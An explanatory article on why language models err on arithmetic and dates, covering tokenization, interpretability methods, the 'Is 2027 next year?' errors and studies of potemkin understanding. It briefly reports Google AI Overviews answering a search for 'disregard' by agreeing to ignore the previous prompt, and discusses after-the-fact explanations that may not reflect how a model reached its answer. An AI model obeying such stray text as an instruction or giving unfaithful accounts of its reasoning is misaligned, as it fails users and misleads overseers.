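# Why language models make arithmetic and calendar errors: recalled facts, heuristic computation and explained reasoning

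## How a language model arrives at a number or a date

A large language model is a neural network that generates a reply by repeatedly producing the next small piece of text. It learns to work with numbers and dates by training on enormous quantities of text, rather than being programmed with the rules of arithmetic or the calendar. As a result, a model can correctly state that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, then give an answer that breaks this rule. This can happen because different processes may produce the rule and the answer. The model may be recalling a stored fact, computing a result inside the network, or writing an explanation. All three appear as text, so telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the model works.

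### Tokens

A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes, so the network receives tokens rather than digits or letters as such. Most tokenizers use some variant of byte pair encoding, which *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes. The method starts from single characters, merges the pair that most often occurs together in a large body of text into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size. This keeps common words whole but splits numbers haphazardly, because how often a string of digits appears in text has little to do with place value. For example, the tokenizer of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, might have a token for 710 but none for 711.

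Developers now split numbers into tokens more consistently, but their methods differ. Some give every digit its own token. Others create a token for every string of one, two or three digits and break longer numbers into groups of up to three, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both methods remain in use. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen models use single digits, while OpenAI's latest open models and the newer versions of Meta's Llama have tokens for everything up to three digits.

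Tokenizers that split numbers into three-digit groups normally start from the left, whereas people group digits from the right. So 8302080 becomes 830, 208, 0, where a person would write 8,302,080. Adding 3529456, split as 352, 945, 6, gives 11831536, split as 118, 315, 36. The units digit has its own token in both numbers being added but shares one with the tens digit in the answer. *IGC* (2025) notes more generally that in Llama 3.1 8B, which token holds the units digit depends on the length of the whole number, so the network cannot determine a digit's place value from the token alone.

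Dates fare worse. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, give the example of 20250312, the twelfth of March 2025, which a tokenizer may cut into 202, 503 and 12. The middle piece holds the last digit of the year and the whole of the month. They also compared how different tokenizers cut 10271606, which is 27 October 1606 in American order:

| Tokenizer | Pieces |
|---|---|
| OLMo | 10 / 27 / 16 / 06 |
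| GPT-3 | 1027 / 16 / 06 |
| Llama 3, GPT-4o | 102 / 716 / 06 |
| Qwen, Gemma | 1 / 0 / 2 / 7 / 1 / 6 / 0 / 6 |

Only OLMo, an open research model, keeps the month and the day as separate tokens, and even it splits the year in half.

### The forward pass

The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer reads from this list and adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the running list the residual stream and treated it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. That picture has lasted. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, still build on it, and write the work of layer $\ell$ as

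$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after that layer. "Attn" is attention, which moves information between positions: at each token it gives weights to that token and the earlier ones, and adds in a mixture of what it reads there. "MLP" (multilayer perceptron) is a bank of artificial neurons that works on each position separately. Since every step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the original token's list plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers can therefore ask how much one component contributed. It also means that a layer can erase an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

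After the last layer, the model converts the list of numbers at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the next token comes from those scores. A single run from input to next token is called a forward pass. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, on the input "36+59=". The model has to produce the answer at the position of the equals sign, so attention must bring information about 36 and 59 there from the earlier positions.

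In a forward pass through a network of $L$ layers, information travels at most $L$ steps, because each position reads only from the layer below (*Ceiling of a Task*, 2026). To do more steps in sequence, the model has to write a token. That token joins the input, and a new pass starts at the first layer. Writing $T$ tokens gives $T$ passes, each of which can build on the tokens already written.

When a model writes "15", every layer can use that number in computing later tokens. A 15 represented only deep inside the network is not available to every layer, because attention lets later positions read the intermediate results of earlier ones only in higher layers. For example, layer 31 can use a result from layer 30 at an earlier position, but layer 5 cannot. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) points out that the written token is the only way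 to return information to lower layers, and that it carries little information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000$, or about 17, bits.

A model writes from left to right, which is awkward for addition because addition on paper runs from right to left. In the seven-digit sum above, the model has to write 118 before it has written any of the later digits, whose columns might produce a carry (the amount passed to the next column when a column of digits sums to 10 or more).

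### Three routes to 95, and an explanation

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36+59 and told it to answer in one word. It replied 95. The one-word limit left no room for written working, so the model had to arrive at the answer before writing it.

A model that answers 95 when asked for 36+59 could have used recall, meaning it produced an answer stored from training text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) raises the possibility that a model memorizes large addition tables. This is plausible for numbers below 100, since there are only 10,000 ordered pairs. The alternative is heuristic computation, in which the model works out the result within a forward pass by combining approximate or partial rules. Similarly, a person who sees 48 × 52 may notice that the product must be near 2,500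 and end in 6, which rules out nearly every candidate. Lindsey and colleagues traced the 95 to a mixture of rough and exact rules, but the reply would look the same if the model had recalled it. The two routes can also overlap, since a computation may use small stored facts such as 6+9=15.

A model can likewise recall a date's weekday or work it out. A great deal of text about the first Moon landing includes the fact that 20 July 1969 was a Sunday, but a model would probably have to work out the weekday of 27 October 1606.

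A model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. To add 36 and 59, it might write that 6 and 9 make 15, so the units digit is 5 with 1 to carry; that 3, 5 and 1 make 9; and that the answer is therefore 95. By the time the model reaches the answer, both digits are already in its input, and the last forward pass has little to do beyond combining them. But every token of the working also comes from a forward pass. Writing "15" after "6 and 9 make" still takes either recall or heuristic computation, on a smaller problem. Written reasoning breaks a task into pieces that a single pass can manage, and if a pass gets one of the pieces wrong, the wrong digit becomes input for everything after it.

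After the one-word answer, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model, "Briefly, how did you get that?" It described the school method, with the carried 1. Whether that description was accurate is a separate question from whether 95 was correct. The description was an after-the-fact explanation, produced by new forward passes with 95 already in the input. Through attention, those passes could access internal results from earlier positions, which may include traces of how the model reached its answer. But nothing in the architecture forces the model to use them, and its training text contains many human explanations of addition that it could draw on instead.

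An explanation written after the answer can have the same wording as a chain of thought written before it. "Six and nine make fifteen, carry the one" can help produce the answer only if the model writes it first, and even then the model may not have used it. Researchers call an explanation or a chain of thought faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer.

### How researchers look inside

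Researchers cannot tell from the output alone which route a model took, so they examine the network's internal activity. They mostly study features rather than single neurons, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A feature is a direction or learned unit in the activity that responds to a recognizable property, such as "the sum ends in 5". Barez and colleagues say that a feature's activity should predict the property, and that changing this activity should change the model's behavior accordingly. A pathway is a chain of features or components through which one part of the input influences the output.

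The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some quantity from a model's internal activity. To look for the units digit of a sum, researchers could run a model on thousands of additions and record the residual stream at the equals sign after a given layer. They would then label each recording with the correct digit, train the classifier on most of the recordings and test it on the rest. Bhatia and colleagues trained a probe at each layer of several Qwen models to distinguish prompts that give the same date in two formats from prompts that give two different dates.

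A successful probe shows that the information is present in readable form, but not that the model uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls this distinction well established. The probe may also be reading a different property from the one it is named after. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may actually be detecting which word is present. Similarly, a probe for "the sum is above 100" could score well by detecting that the first number is large. A more powerful classifier does not solve this, because it may find patterns that the network never uses, as researchers quoted in *Probing Classifiers* (2021) warned.

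*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example of how a model can contain the information needed to answer correctly without using it in its output. Suppose the right answer is either 0 or 1. The model always gives answer 0 a score of 0. It gives answer 1 a score of −2 when the right answer is 0, and −1 when the right answer is 1. Answer 0 always has the higher score, so the model is wrong whenever the right answer is 1. Yet anyone who could see the score for answer 1 could always tell which answer was right.

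Testing whether a model uses an internal representation requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing the model's internal activity and watching the output. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence to complete with the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. They then suppressed the features for Texas and switched on features for California taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used a representation of the state to reach its answer.

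A successful intervention does not show that the model used only one route to the answer. In the Dallas case, Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut operating alongside the two-step route. The strength of the intervention matters too. They suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, which the network may never do on its own, and some swaps needed a much stronger intervention than others. A failed intervention is even harder to interpret, because other components can compensate for the one that researchers disable (the hydra effect). An unchanged answer therefore does not prove that the disabled component was inactive.

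Both of these tools need a guess about where to look. An attribution graph supplies guesses. It is a partial map, for one prompt, of which features influenced which others and the output. To make one, Ameisen and colleagues first train a replacement model, in which features that people can (mostly) interpret stand in for the MLP neurons. For a given prompt they add correction terms for whatever the replacement gets wrong, and hold the attention weights at the values they had in the original model. With those fixed, influence reduces to simple arithmetic. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

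$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

the activity of the source times the strength of the connection, and the input to $t$ is the sum of the edges that arrive at it. The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. An algorithm prunes it to the influential part, typically removing nine nodes in ten at the cost of a fifth of the behavior the graph explains, and the researchers group similar features by hand.

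The resulting graph is a hypothesis about how the model reached its output. The corrected replacement model reproduces the original model's output on that prompt exactly, but two systems can reach the same output in different ways, so Ameisen and colleagues test the hypothesis by intervening in the original model on the features identified in the graph. Because the method holds attention fixed, a graph for 36+59 can show that information about the 6 moved to the equals sign and what it influenced there, but not why attention moved it.

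Using the tools released in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), anyone can make such graphs for popular models with downloadable weights. But each graph explains only one token. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods of this kind have the same limit, and that behavior spread over many tokens remains hard to trace. The limit hardly matters when the answer is a single token, such as 95, but a forty-token chain of thought would need forty graphs and an explanation of how they connect.

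## Stating a rule correctly and then breaking it

Tracing a single token takes a lot of work, so it helps to know first which errors are worth tracing. This section covers errors in which the model states a rule correctly and has all the inputs the rule needs, but gives an answer that contradicts the rule. For example, a model might correctly state that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, but write that 2300 will be a leap year. The model may state the rule before or after the answer.

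### Look-alikes

Other failures can produce the same wrong answer, the simplest being that the model has not learned the full rule. A model that has learned only that every fourth year is a leap year will also classify 2300 as one, but it does so by correctly applying the rule it learned.

A model can also lack an input, such as today's date. Its training text ends at some date and the network has no clock, so the current date has to come from the prompt or from text that the model looks up. A missing date seems to have caused an error in May 2025 in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes above the search results. Android Authority (2025) reported that an overview answered "Is it 2025?" with a no and gave the year as 2024, although it had the day and month right. Comparing two years is easy, but the overview was using the wrong current year.

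Sometimes the model answers a different question from the one the user asked. Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) reported that people who searched for the word "disregard" in May 2026 got a reply agreeing to ignore the previous prompt instead of a definition. The model had treated the word as an instruction, so the reply doesn't show whether it could have defined the word.

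Chatbots usually pick each token at random, weighted by the model's scores, so the same question can get different answers. A search summary can also vary because the pages behind it may change. Sims, in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day*, notes that Google sometimes shows different overviews for the same query repeated seconds apart. Google had fixed the answer to "Is it 2025?" by 30 May, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI Overview now correctly answers it's 2025* (2025). But Schwartz (2025), in *Google AI Overview thinks it's still 2024, sometimes*, still got 2024 about a tenth of the time.

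An error that occurs one time in ten is still a failure, but it needs a different explanation from one that occurs every time, because the model usually gets the answer right.

### Telling the causes apart

A short series of questions separates most of these causes. For leap years, it could go like this:

1. Ask for the rule: "When is a century year a leap year?"
2. Ask for an application, with every input in the question: "Is 2300 a leap year?"
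3. In a new conversation, show the model its own answer and ask whether it is correct.
4. Repeat the whole series, say twenty times, with other years and some changes of wording.

The year 2300 is a better choice than 1900 because so many texts use 1900 as their example that the model may recall the answer. If the question depends on today's date, the tester should include the date in the prompt. Step 3 needs a new conversation because models often change an answer when a user questions it, whether or not it was right. The tester should also give the model some correct answers to check, since otherwise a model that rejects everything would appear to catch all its errors.

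| What happens | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The model gets the rule wrong | It does not know the rule |
| The answer becomes right once the prompt includes a missing fact | It lacked an input |
| The answer becomes right once the tester rewords the question | It misread the question |
| The answer is right on most repeats | Random variation |
| The rule is right, but the answer is wrong on most repeats | It states the rule and breaks it |

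In the last case, if the model rejects its own wrong answer during the check in step 3, it can apparently use the rule to judge an answer but not to produce one. If it accepts the wrong answer, the rule seems to have little effect on either task.

Twenty repeats are too few to rule out an occasional error, because a model that errs one time in ten would answer all twenty correctly about 12% of the time. Most public examples circulate as single screenshots, which don't show how often the error occurs.

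### A birthday on the last day of February

*PAL* (2022), a paper about having language models write programs instead of doing calculations themselves, contains a good example. The question concerns Jane, who was born on the last day of February 2001. Today is her sixteenth birthday, and the model has to give the date 24 hours later. It wrote out its reasoning before answering:

| What the model wrote | Correct? |
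|---|---|
| The last day of February is the 28th | Yes, for 2001 |
| Jane was born on 02/28/2001 | Yes |
| Today is 02/28/2017 | Yes |
| 24 hours later is 02/29/2017 | No: 2017 was not a leap year, so the date is 03/01/2017 |

Before the last line, the model had already written the starting date and stated that February ends on the 28th. Adding 1 to 28 would give its wrong answer, and that shortcut works on every day except the last of the month. *PAL* reports that errors of this kind were especially common when the interval crossed a month boundary, which is consistent with the model adding to the day number without checking the length of the month.

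The first line was about 2001, and the model may instead have followed its own rule but mistakenly treated 2017 as a leap year. The transcript doesn't show whether this happened, but asking the same model whether 2017 was a leap year would have helped.

Unlike date benchmarks, which count how often models get such questions wrong, a transcript shows where in the reply the error occurs. This transcript is from 2022, and models have become far more capable since, but a similar contradiction appeared in January 2026 on a much easier question.

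### "Is 2027 next year?"

Landymore (2026), in *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027*, put this question to several systems in the middle of that January. The AI Overview answered no, and then made a series of claims:

| Claim in the overview | Correct? |
|---|---|
| 2027 is not next year | No |
| 2027 is two years away | No, it was one year away |
| The current year is 2026 | Yes |
| Next year is 2028 | No |
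| The year after that is 2027 | No |
| 2027 is a common year starting on a Friday | Yes |

The last of the six claims is correct, though it is the hardest to work out. Reference works often describe years in exactly those words, so the model probably recalled the phrase or took it from a web page. Getting from 2026 to 2027 only requires adding 1.

The overview had the input it needed but never stated the rule that next year is the current year plus one. The two chatbots came closer to stating it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first said that 2027 was not next year. It then gave the date as Thursday, 15 January 2026, wrote that next year would be 2027, and changed its answer to yes. ChatGPT, running the free version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, also answered no at first, then apologized and wrote that 2027 was next year because the current year was 2026. In both replies, the correct reasoning came after the wrong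 answer, so it could only correct the mistake.

Google's newer Gemini 3 got the question right when Landymore tried it. NDTV Profit's *'Room For Improvement'* (2026) mentions a user's screenshot that appears to show xAI's chatbot Grok making the same mistake.

Some overviews gave a different wrong answer. Mint's *Google's AI overview says 2026 is next year. Elon Musk reacts* quotes one that gave the current year as 2025 and next year as 2026. This overview applied the rule correctly to the wrong date, although Arora (2026), in *Elon Musk Takes A Swipe At Google After Confusing Search Result*, pointed out that the same results page listed 2026 as the current year and 2027 as the next. The same query therefore produced two kinds of failure in the same month, and only the overview that correctly gave the current year as 2026 is a candidate for the error defined above.

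#### Possible explanations

The models may have been repeating statements that were true in 2025, when 2027 was two years away and not next year. They all learned mostly from text written before January 2026, so a model that relied on the usual statements about 2027 would have started making errors on 1 January 2026, even though the model had not changed. This would explain why systems from different companies made the same mistake and why the overview contained the phrase "two years away". It does not explain the claim that next year was 2028.

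The order in which the models wrote their replies may explain more. They wrote "No" before writing down the current year or adding anything to it, and the rest of each reply continued from that "No". If next year is not 2027, it has to be some other year, and the overview supplied 2028. The chatbots wrote out the correct reasoning and then reversed themselves. Schwartz had seen something similar in 2025, when an overview replied, "No, it is not 2025. The current year is 2025." Search Engine Land (2025) also reported an overview claiming that it both was and was not 2025. Out-of-date text could explain why the first word was "No" rather than "Yes", which committing to an answer too early does not explain, so the two explanations complement each other.

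A third possibility, for AI Overviews, is that the error came from the web pages that Google's search retrieves for the model. Pages from 2025 would contain the outdated statements, and once the error went viral, other pages quoted it. *Google AI's Temporal Glitch*, AIChief's summary of a report in The Verge, says that overviews later cited Instagram and Reddit posts making fun of the mistake. But overviews can also make errors that aren't in their sources. WashU (2026) describes an audit in which researchers at Washington University in St. Louis divided overviews into 98,020 checkable claims and found that the cited pages failed to support or contradicted about 11% of them. Nothing in the replies from ChatGPT and Claude suggests that they had looked anything up.

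These explanations would be fairly easy to test. If out-of-date text causes the error, models asked in January 2026 whether 2027 is next year should get it wrong, but should have no trouble with whether 2041 is the year after 2040. If the model commits to an answer too early, asking it to write the current year first should help. If retrieved pages cause the error, it should disappear when the model cannot search.

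Nobody seems to have published such a comparison or traced the error inside any of these models. An attribution graph would suit this error quite well because the mistake appears in the first word. But making one requires access to the network's internal activity, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not give outsiders for their commercial models.

#### Whether it lasted

The error persisted in AI Overviews for at least several months. Mint reported in January that Google seemed to have turned off the overview for the original query, but that adding the words "AI Overview" brought it back. A comment on the page of Marcus's *Google liable for hallucinations*, apparently by a reader, mentions a screenshot from 2 May 2026 in which an overview again put 2027 two years away. AIChief's undated summary describes the 2027 error as occasional. The summary is probably from late May or later, because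 it also mentions that Google was withholding overviews for "disregard", a problem that Android Authority reported on 22 May.

This is thin evidence, just one person's screenshot and a second-hand summary, and neither shows how often this happens. There seem to be no comparable later reports about ChatGPT or Claude.

### Potemkin understanding

People share screenshots because the answers are wrong, so a collection of them cannot show how common an error is. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tried to measure how often models fail to use a concept they can define. The title refers to Potemkin villages, fake settlements made up only of impressive façades.

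Their argument starts from why exams work for people. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of a haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0,1\}$ that marks each piece as valid or invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the usual misunderstandings. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of such questions a keystone set $S$. If $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people actually have, then

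$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

A model has potemkin understanding of a concept if it answers every question in $S$ correctly but its interpretation $f$ differs from the correct one, $f^*$. This is possible because a model's interpretation need not be in $\mathcal{F}_h$, the set of ways people interpret the concept. Passing the exam is therefore much weaker evidence of understanding for a model than for a person.

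For the main experiment, they chose 32 concepts from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases, and treated a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define each concept, then to classify examples of it, generate new examples under given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The potemkin rate is a measure of how often a model got the other tasks wrong after defining the concept correctly:

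| Task | Overall | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generate | 0.40 | 0.23 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit | 0.40 | 0.29 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2-VL) |

For the classification questions, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that guessing, which would get half of the answers right, would score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models were wrong a little over a quarter of the time.

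In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to rhyme when it had to use the scheme, and then correctly judged that its words did not rhyme. To explain the scheme, a model only has to produce the kind of text that is common in training data, but to rhyme it needs information about how words sound. Tokens do not directly provide this information, just as they do not directly provide the digits in a number.

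Mancoridis and colleagues measured how often models disagreed with themselves. They asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the result fitted the concept. They also doubled these error rates, so the overall score of 0.22 means the models disagreed with themselves about 11% of the time. Scores ranged from 0.03 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o.

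Mancoridis and colleagues also ran an automated test. When a model answered a standard benchmark question correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded its answers. It also graded answers that it had made slightly wrong on purpose. The overall potemkin rate was 0.62, again doubled. They call this a lower bound because the test doesn't count mistakes that the model approves, while any mismatch means that either the answer or the grade was wrong.

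These last two tests are hard to interpret because they rank the models so differently. o3-mini almost never disagreed with itself on the first but scored 0.66 on the second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61 on the first and had the lowest rate of any model on the second, 0.36. If both tests measured how coherent a model's concepts are, we would expect their results to agree more closely.

Mancoridis and colleagues answer two objections to the main experiment. The first is that a correct definition alone is weak evidence of understanding, since teachers also want to see students apply a formula a few times. They repeated the analysis using only cases in which the model had also classified some examples correctly, and found that performance on further examples was only modestly better. The second objection is that people might fail these tasks too. Their reply to this is weaker, because they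 give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but no human scores to compare with the models'.

The definition is also too strict if a single wrong answer is enough to make $f \neq f^*$. By that standard, a poet who miscounts the syllables of one haiku does not understand haikus, but people make careless mistakes with rules they know well, especially in arithmetic. The potemkin rates are good evidence that a model's correct definition of a concept doesn't reliably predict whether the model will apply it correctly, but they don't show whether the concept or its application is at fault. One proposed explanation, the "split-brain" account, is that models use separate pathways to state rules and to apply them. Mancoridis and colleagues examined only the models' output, so their results can't confirm this.

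### When the prompt contains the rule

A tester can put the rule in the prompt so that the model doesn't have to recall it. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, did this with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution.

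The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Shojaee and colleagues then supplied the solution algorithm, so that the models only had to follow it. This did not improve performance on the Tower of Hanoi or on Checker Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers, and accuracy collapsed at about the same size as before. The researchers found this surprising because finding a solution should take more computation than carrying it out. It is less surprising if the models had already learned the algorithm, which is in many programming textbooks. In that case, the prompt added no new information, and the models' difficulty was in carrying out the algorithm.

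*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Lawsen credits mostly to Anthropic's Claude Opus, argues that the collapse came largely from the design of the experiments. The clearest mistake concerns River Crossing, another of the four puzzles. It has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, but Shojaee and colleagues counted these cases as failures. This serious flaw does not affect the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle on which they tested the effect of supplying the algorithm.

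Lawsen objects to the Tower of Hanoi results because long solutions run into output limits. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 or 13 disks. But most models collapsed before nine disks, as Lawsen acknowledges, and eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen's revised explanation is that the models ended their answers before reaching the limit, and Lawsen quotes one that stopped to avoid making its answer too long. This may explain some of the failures, but not those in which the model made an illegal or mistaken move partway through, and Shojaee and colleagues recorded many first errors of that kind.

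Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy, though from too few trials for firm statistics. Lawsen takes this as evidence that the models' reasoning was intact. But such a program states the rule and leaves the 32,767 moves to a computer. The result therefore fits rather well with the finding it was meant to undermine, that the models could write down the procedure and still fail to carry it out.

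The chance of an error on each move seems to have increased with the size of the puzzle, even though the rule for choosing a move stayed the same. When Shojaee and colleagues examined the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nearly perfect with five disks, they found almost no correct solutions with eight or more. Even a rare error becomes likely over hundreds of moves, but a constant error rate would have caused a much smaller drop. A model that solves the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, 97% of the time would still solve the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255, about 78% of the time if its chance of a slip on each move stayed the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

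## Recalled facts about numbers and dates

A model that cannot reliably follow a procedure can still get many answers right because it has learned the answers. For example, it can say that a day has 1,440 minutes without multiplying 24 by 60, because that number appears in a lot of text. Training makes this recall possible by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input, until "1,440" becomes the likely continuation of such a question. The model does not store the answer as an entry in a list.

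Two tests help to distinguish recall from computation. The first compares accuracy on common and rare facts. A model that recalls answers should be more accurate on facts that appear often in its training text, while a model with a general method should do about as well on rare numbers as on common ones. The second test changes the problem slightly, for example by asking for the number of minutes in 25 hours (1,500) instead of in a day (1,440). The 25-hour answer is easier to work out but much less common in text, so a model that gets only the one-day answer right probably recalled it.

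Neither test is decisive. A network may also compute better with common numbers because it had more training on them, and a change that looks small can make the problem harder.

### How a model retrieves a fact

Most of the research on recall concerns facts about people, places and companies. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, on about 1,200 prompts each. A typical prompt was "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple". They found three steps:

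1. In the early layers, the MLPs add information about the subject to the residual stream at its last token, here the end of "Beats Music". They add many associations, whether or not the question needs them.
2. Attention brings the relation, "is owned by", to the last position in the prompt.
3. In higher layers, attention at the last position reads from the subject's position and picks out the one association that fits the relation.

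Geva and colleagues examined the first step by converting the residual stream at the subject's position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, as if it had reached the last layer. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included Marvel, Stark and armor. In the higher layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens were words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off a run of early MLPs at that position cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention there cut it by less than 30%.

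For the other two steps, they blocked attention from the last position to parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, and blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%. The rest of the prompt mattered in earlier layers than the subject did, so the relation comes second in the list and the extraction third.

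In GPT-2, the final answer was the top token in the attention output of at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts. At the subject's position, the answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average, so attention did more than copy the subject's most prominent association.

Models also seem to differ in where they store facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-type models, but finds that Qwen-type models store facts more in attention.

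Facts about dates fit this scheme fairly well. In "The Berlin Wall fell in", the wall is the subject and 1989 is one of its associations. So is 1961, the year it went up, and a model that picked the wrong association would give a wrong but plausible year. This explanation of errors is a guess, because Geva and colleagues used only prompts that the models completed correctly. Arithmetic fits less well. In "7 × 8 =", 56 is not a notable association of either number, so a model that recalls the answer must have stored it under the combination.

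### Frequency in the training text

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, could run the frequency test on GPT-J because its training text is public. They counted how often each number appears in the text, then asked questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" The first number was below 100 and the second was at most 50. They measured the gap in accuracy between the most and least frequent tenth of the numbers:

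$$\Delta = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{top } 10\%) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{bottom } 10\%).$$

For arithmetic, the table below uses how often the first number appears. For conversions between units of time, it uses how often the number appears near the unit. The prompt contained eight solved examples.

| Task | Average accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 89.6% | 16.3 points |
| Multiplication | 42.9% | 74.6 points |
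| Minutes to seconds | 49.9% | 72.1 points |
| Years to months | 45.4% | 55.0 points |
| Decades to years | 99.6% | 0 points |

With two solved examples instead of eight, the gap was 77.6 points for multiplication and 16.8 for addition. The exception is the last row, converting decades to years. This only requires adding a zero to the end of the number, and GPT-J seems to have learned it as a rule that works for any number.

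These large gaps don't show that GPT-J recalled the products it got right. If it had stored 24 × 18 = 432 as a fact, its accuracy on that problem should depend on how often the whole equation appears, not on how often 24 does. The gap for multiplication grew to 86 points when Razeghi and colleagues counted how often the first number appeared near the correct answer, which slightly supports recall. Frequency is also confounded with difficulty, because the most common numbers tend to be small or round and therefore easier to multiply. Comparing neighboring numbers reduces this problem, and GPT-J's accuracy still differed by more than 20 points between 23 and the more common 24, but 24 also has more convenient factors. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim.

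They also replaced "plus" with the symbol "#", so the model had to infer the operation from the solved examples. With 16 examples, accuracy on addition fell from 88.6% to 26.2%. The drop is some evidence against GPT-J having a general method for addition, but the model may instead have failed to work out what "#" meant.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by McCoy and colleagues, makes a cleaner comparison, between a common linear formula and a rare one. The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. Multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31 takes the same two steps with numbers of about the same size, but rarely appears in text. The models did better with the common formula. McCoy and colleagues argue that training a system to predict text makes it better at tasks and answers that are common in text, even when the task has a fixed rule and frequency should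 be irrelevant.

All of these models are old. A model that gets nearly every two-digit product right can't have a gap of 75 points, so this test is less informative for newer models. But frequency can still influence the errors that remain.

### A bias toward small digits

In many collections of numbers from the real world, small first digits are more common than large ones. Benford's law gives the probability that a number starts with the digit $d$ as

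$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right),$$

which is about 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found a similar pattern in the training text of the open model OLMo 2 and asked whether models pick up a preference for small digits from such text.

Researchers gave six open models seven kinds of problem, including multiplication, linear equations and number sequences, and chose the problems so that each digit appeared equally often in the correct answers. The models still wrote too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits, a modest excess over the expected 10%. The bias was much stronger in the first incorrect digit of each wrong answer.

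The bias affected even a task with almost no arithmetic. When Llama 3.1 8B had to double the last number in a sequence that ended 2.95, 1.81, 8.26, it wrote that the last number was 1.81. It was more accurate on this task when the last number consisted of 1s and 2s than when it consisted of 8s and 9s.

The preference for small digits appeared mostly in the networks' last layers and came from the MLPs. Shao and colleagues scored each MLP neuron by how strongly it favored each digit, and the totals had a correlation of 0.949 with the digits' frequencies in the training text.

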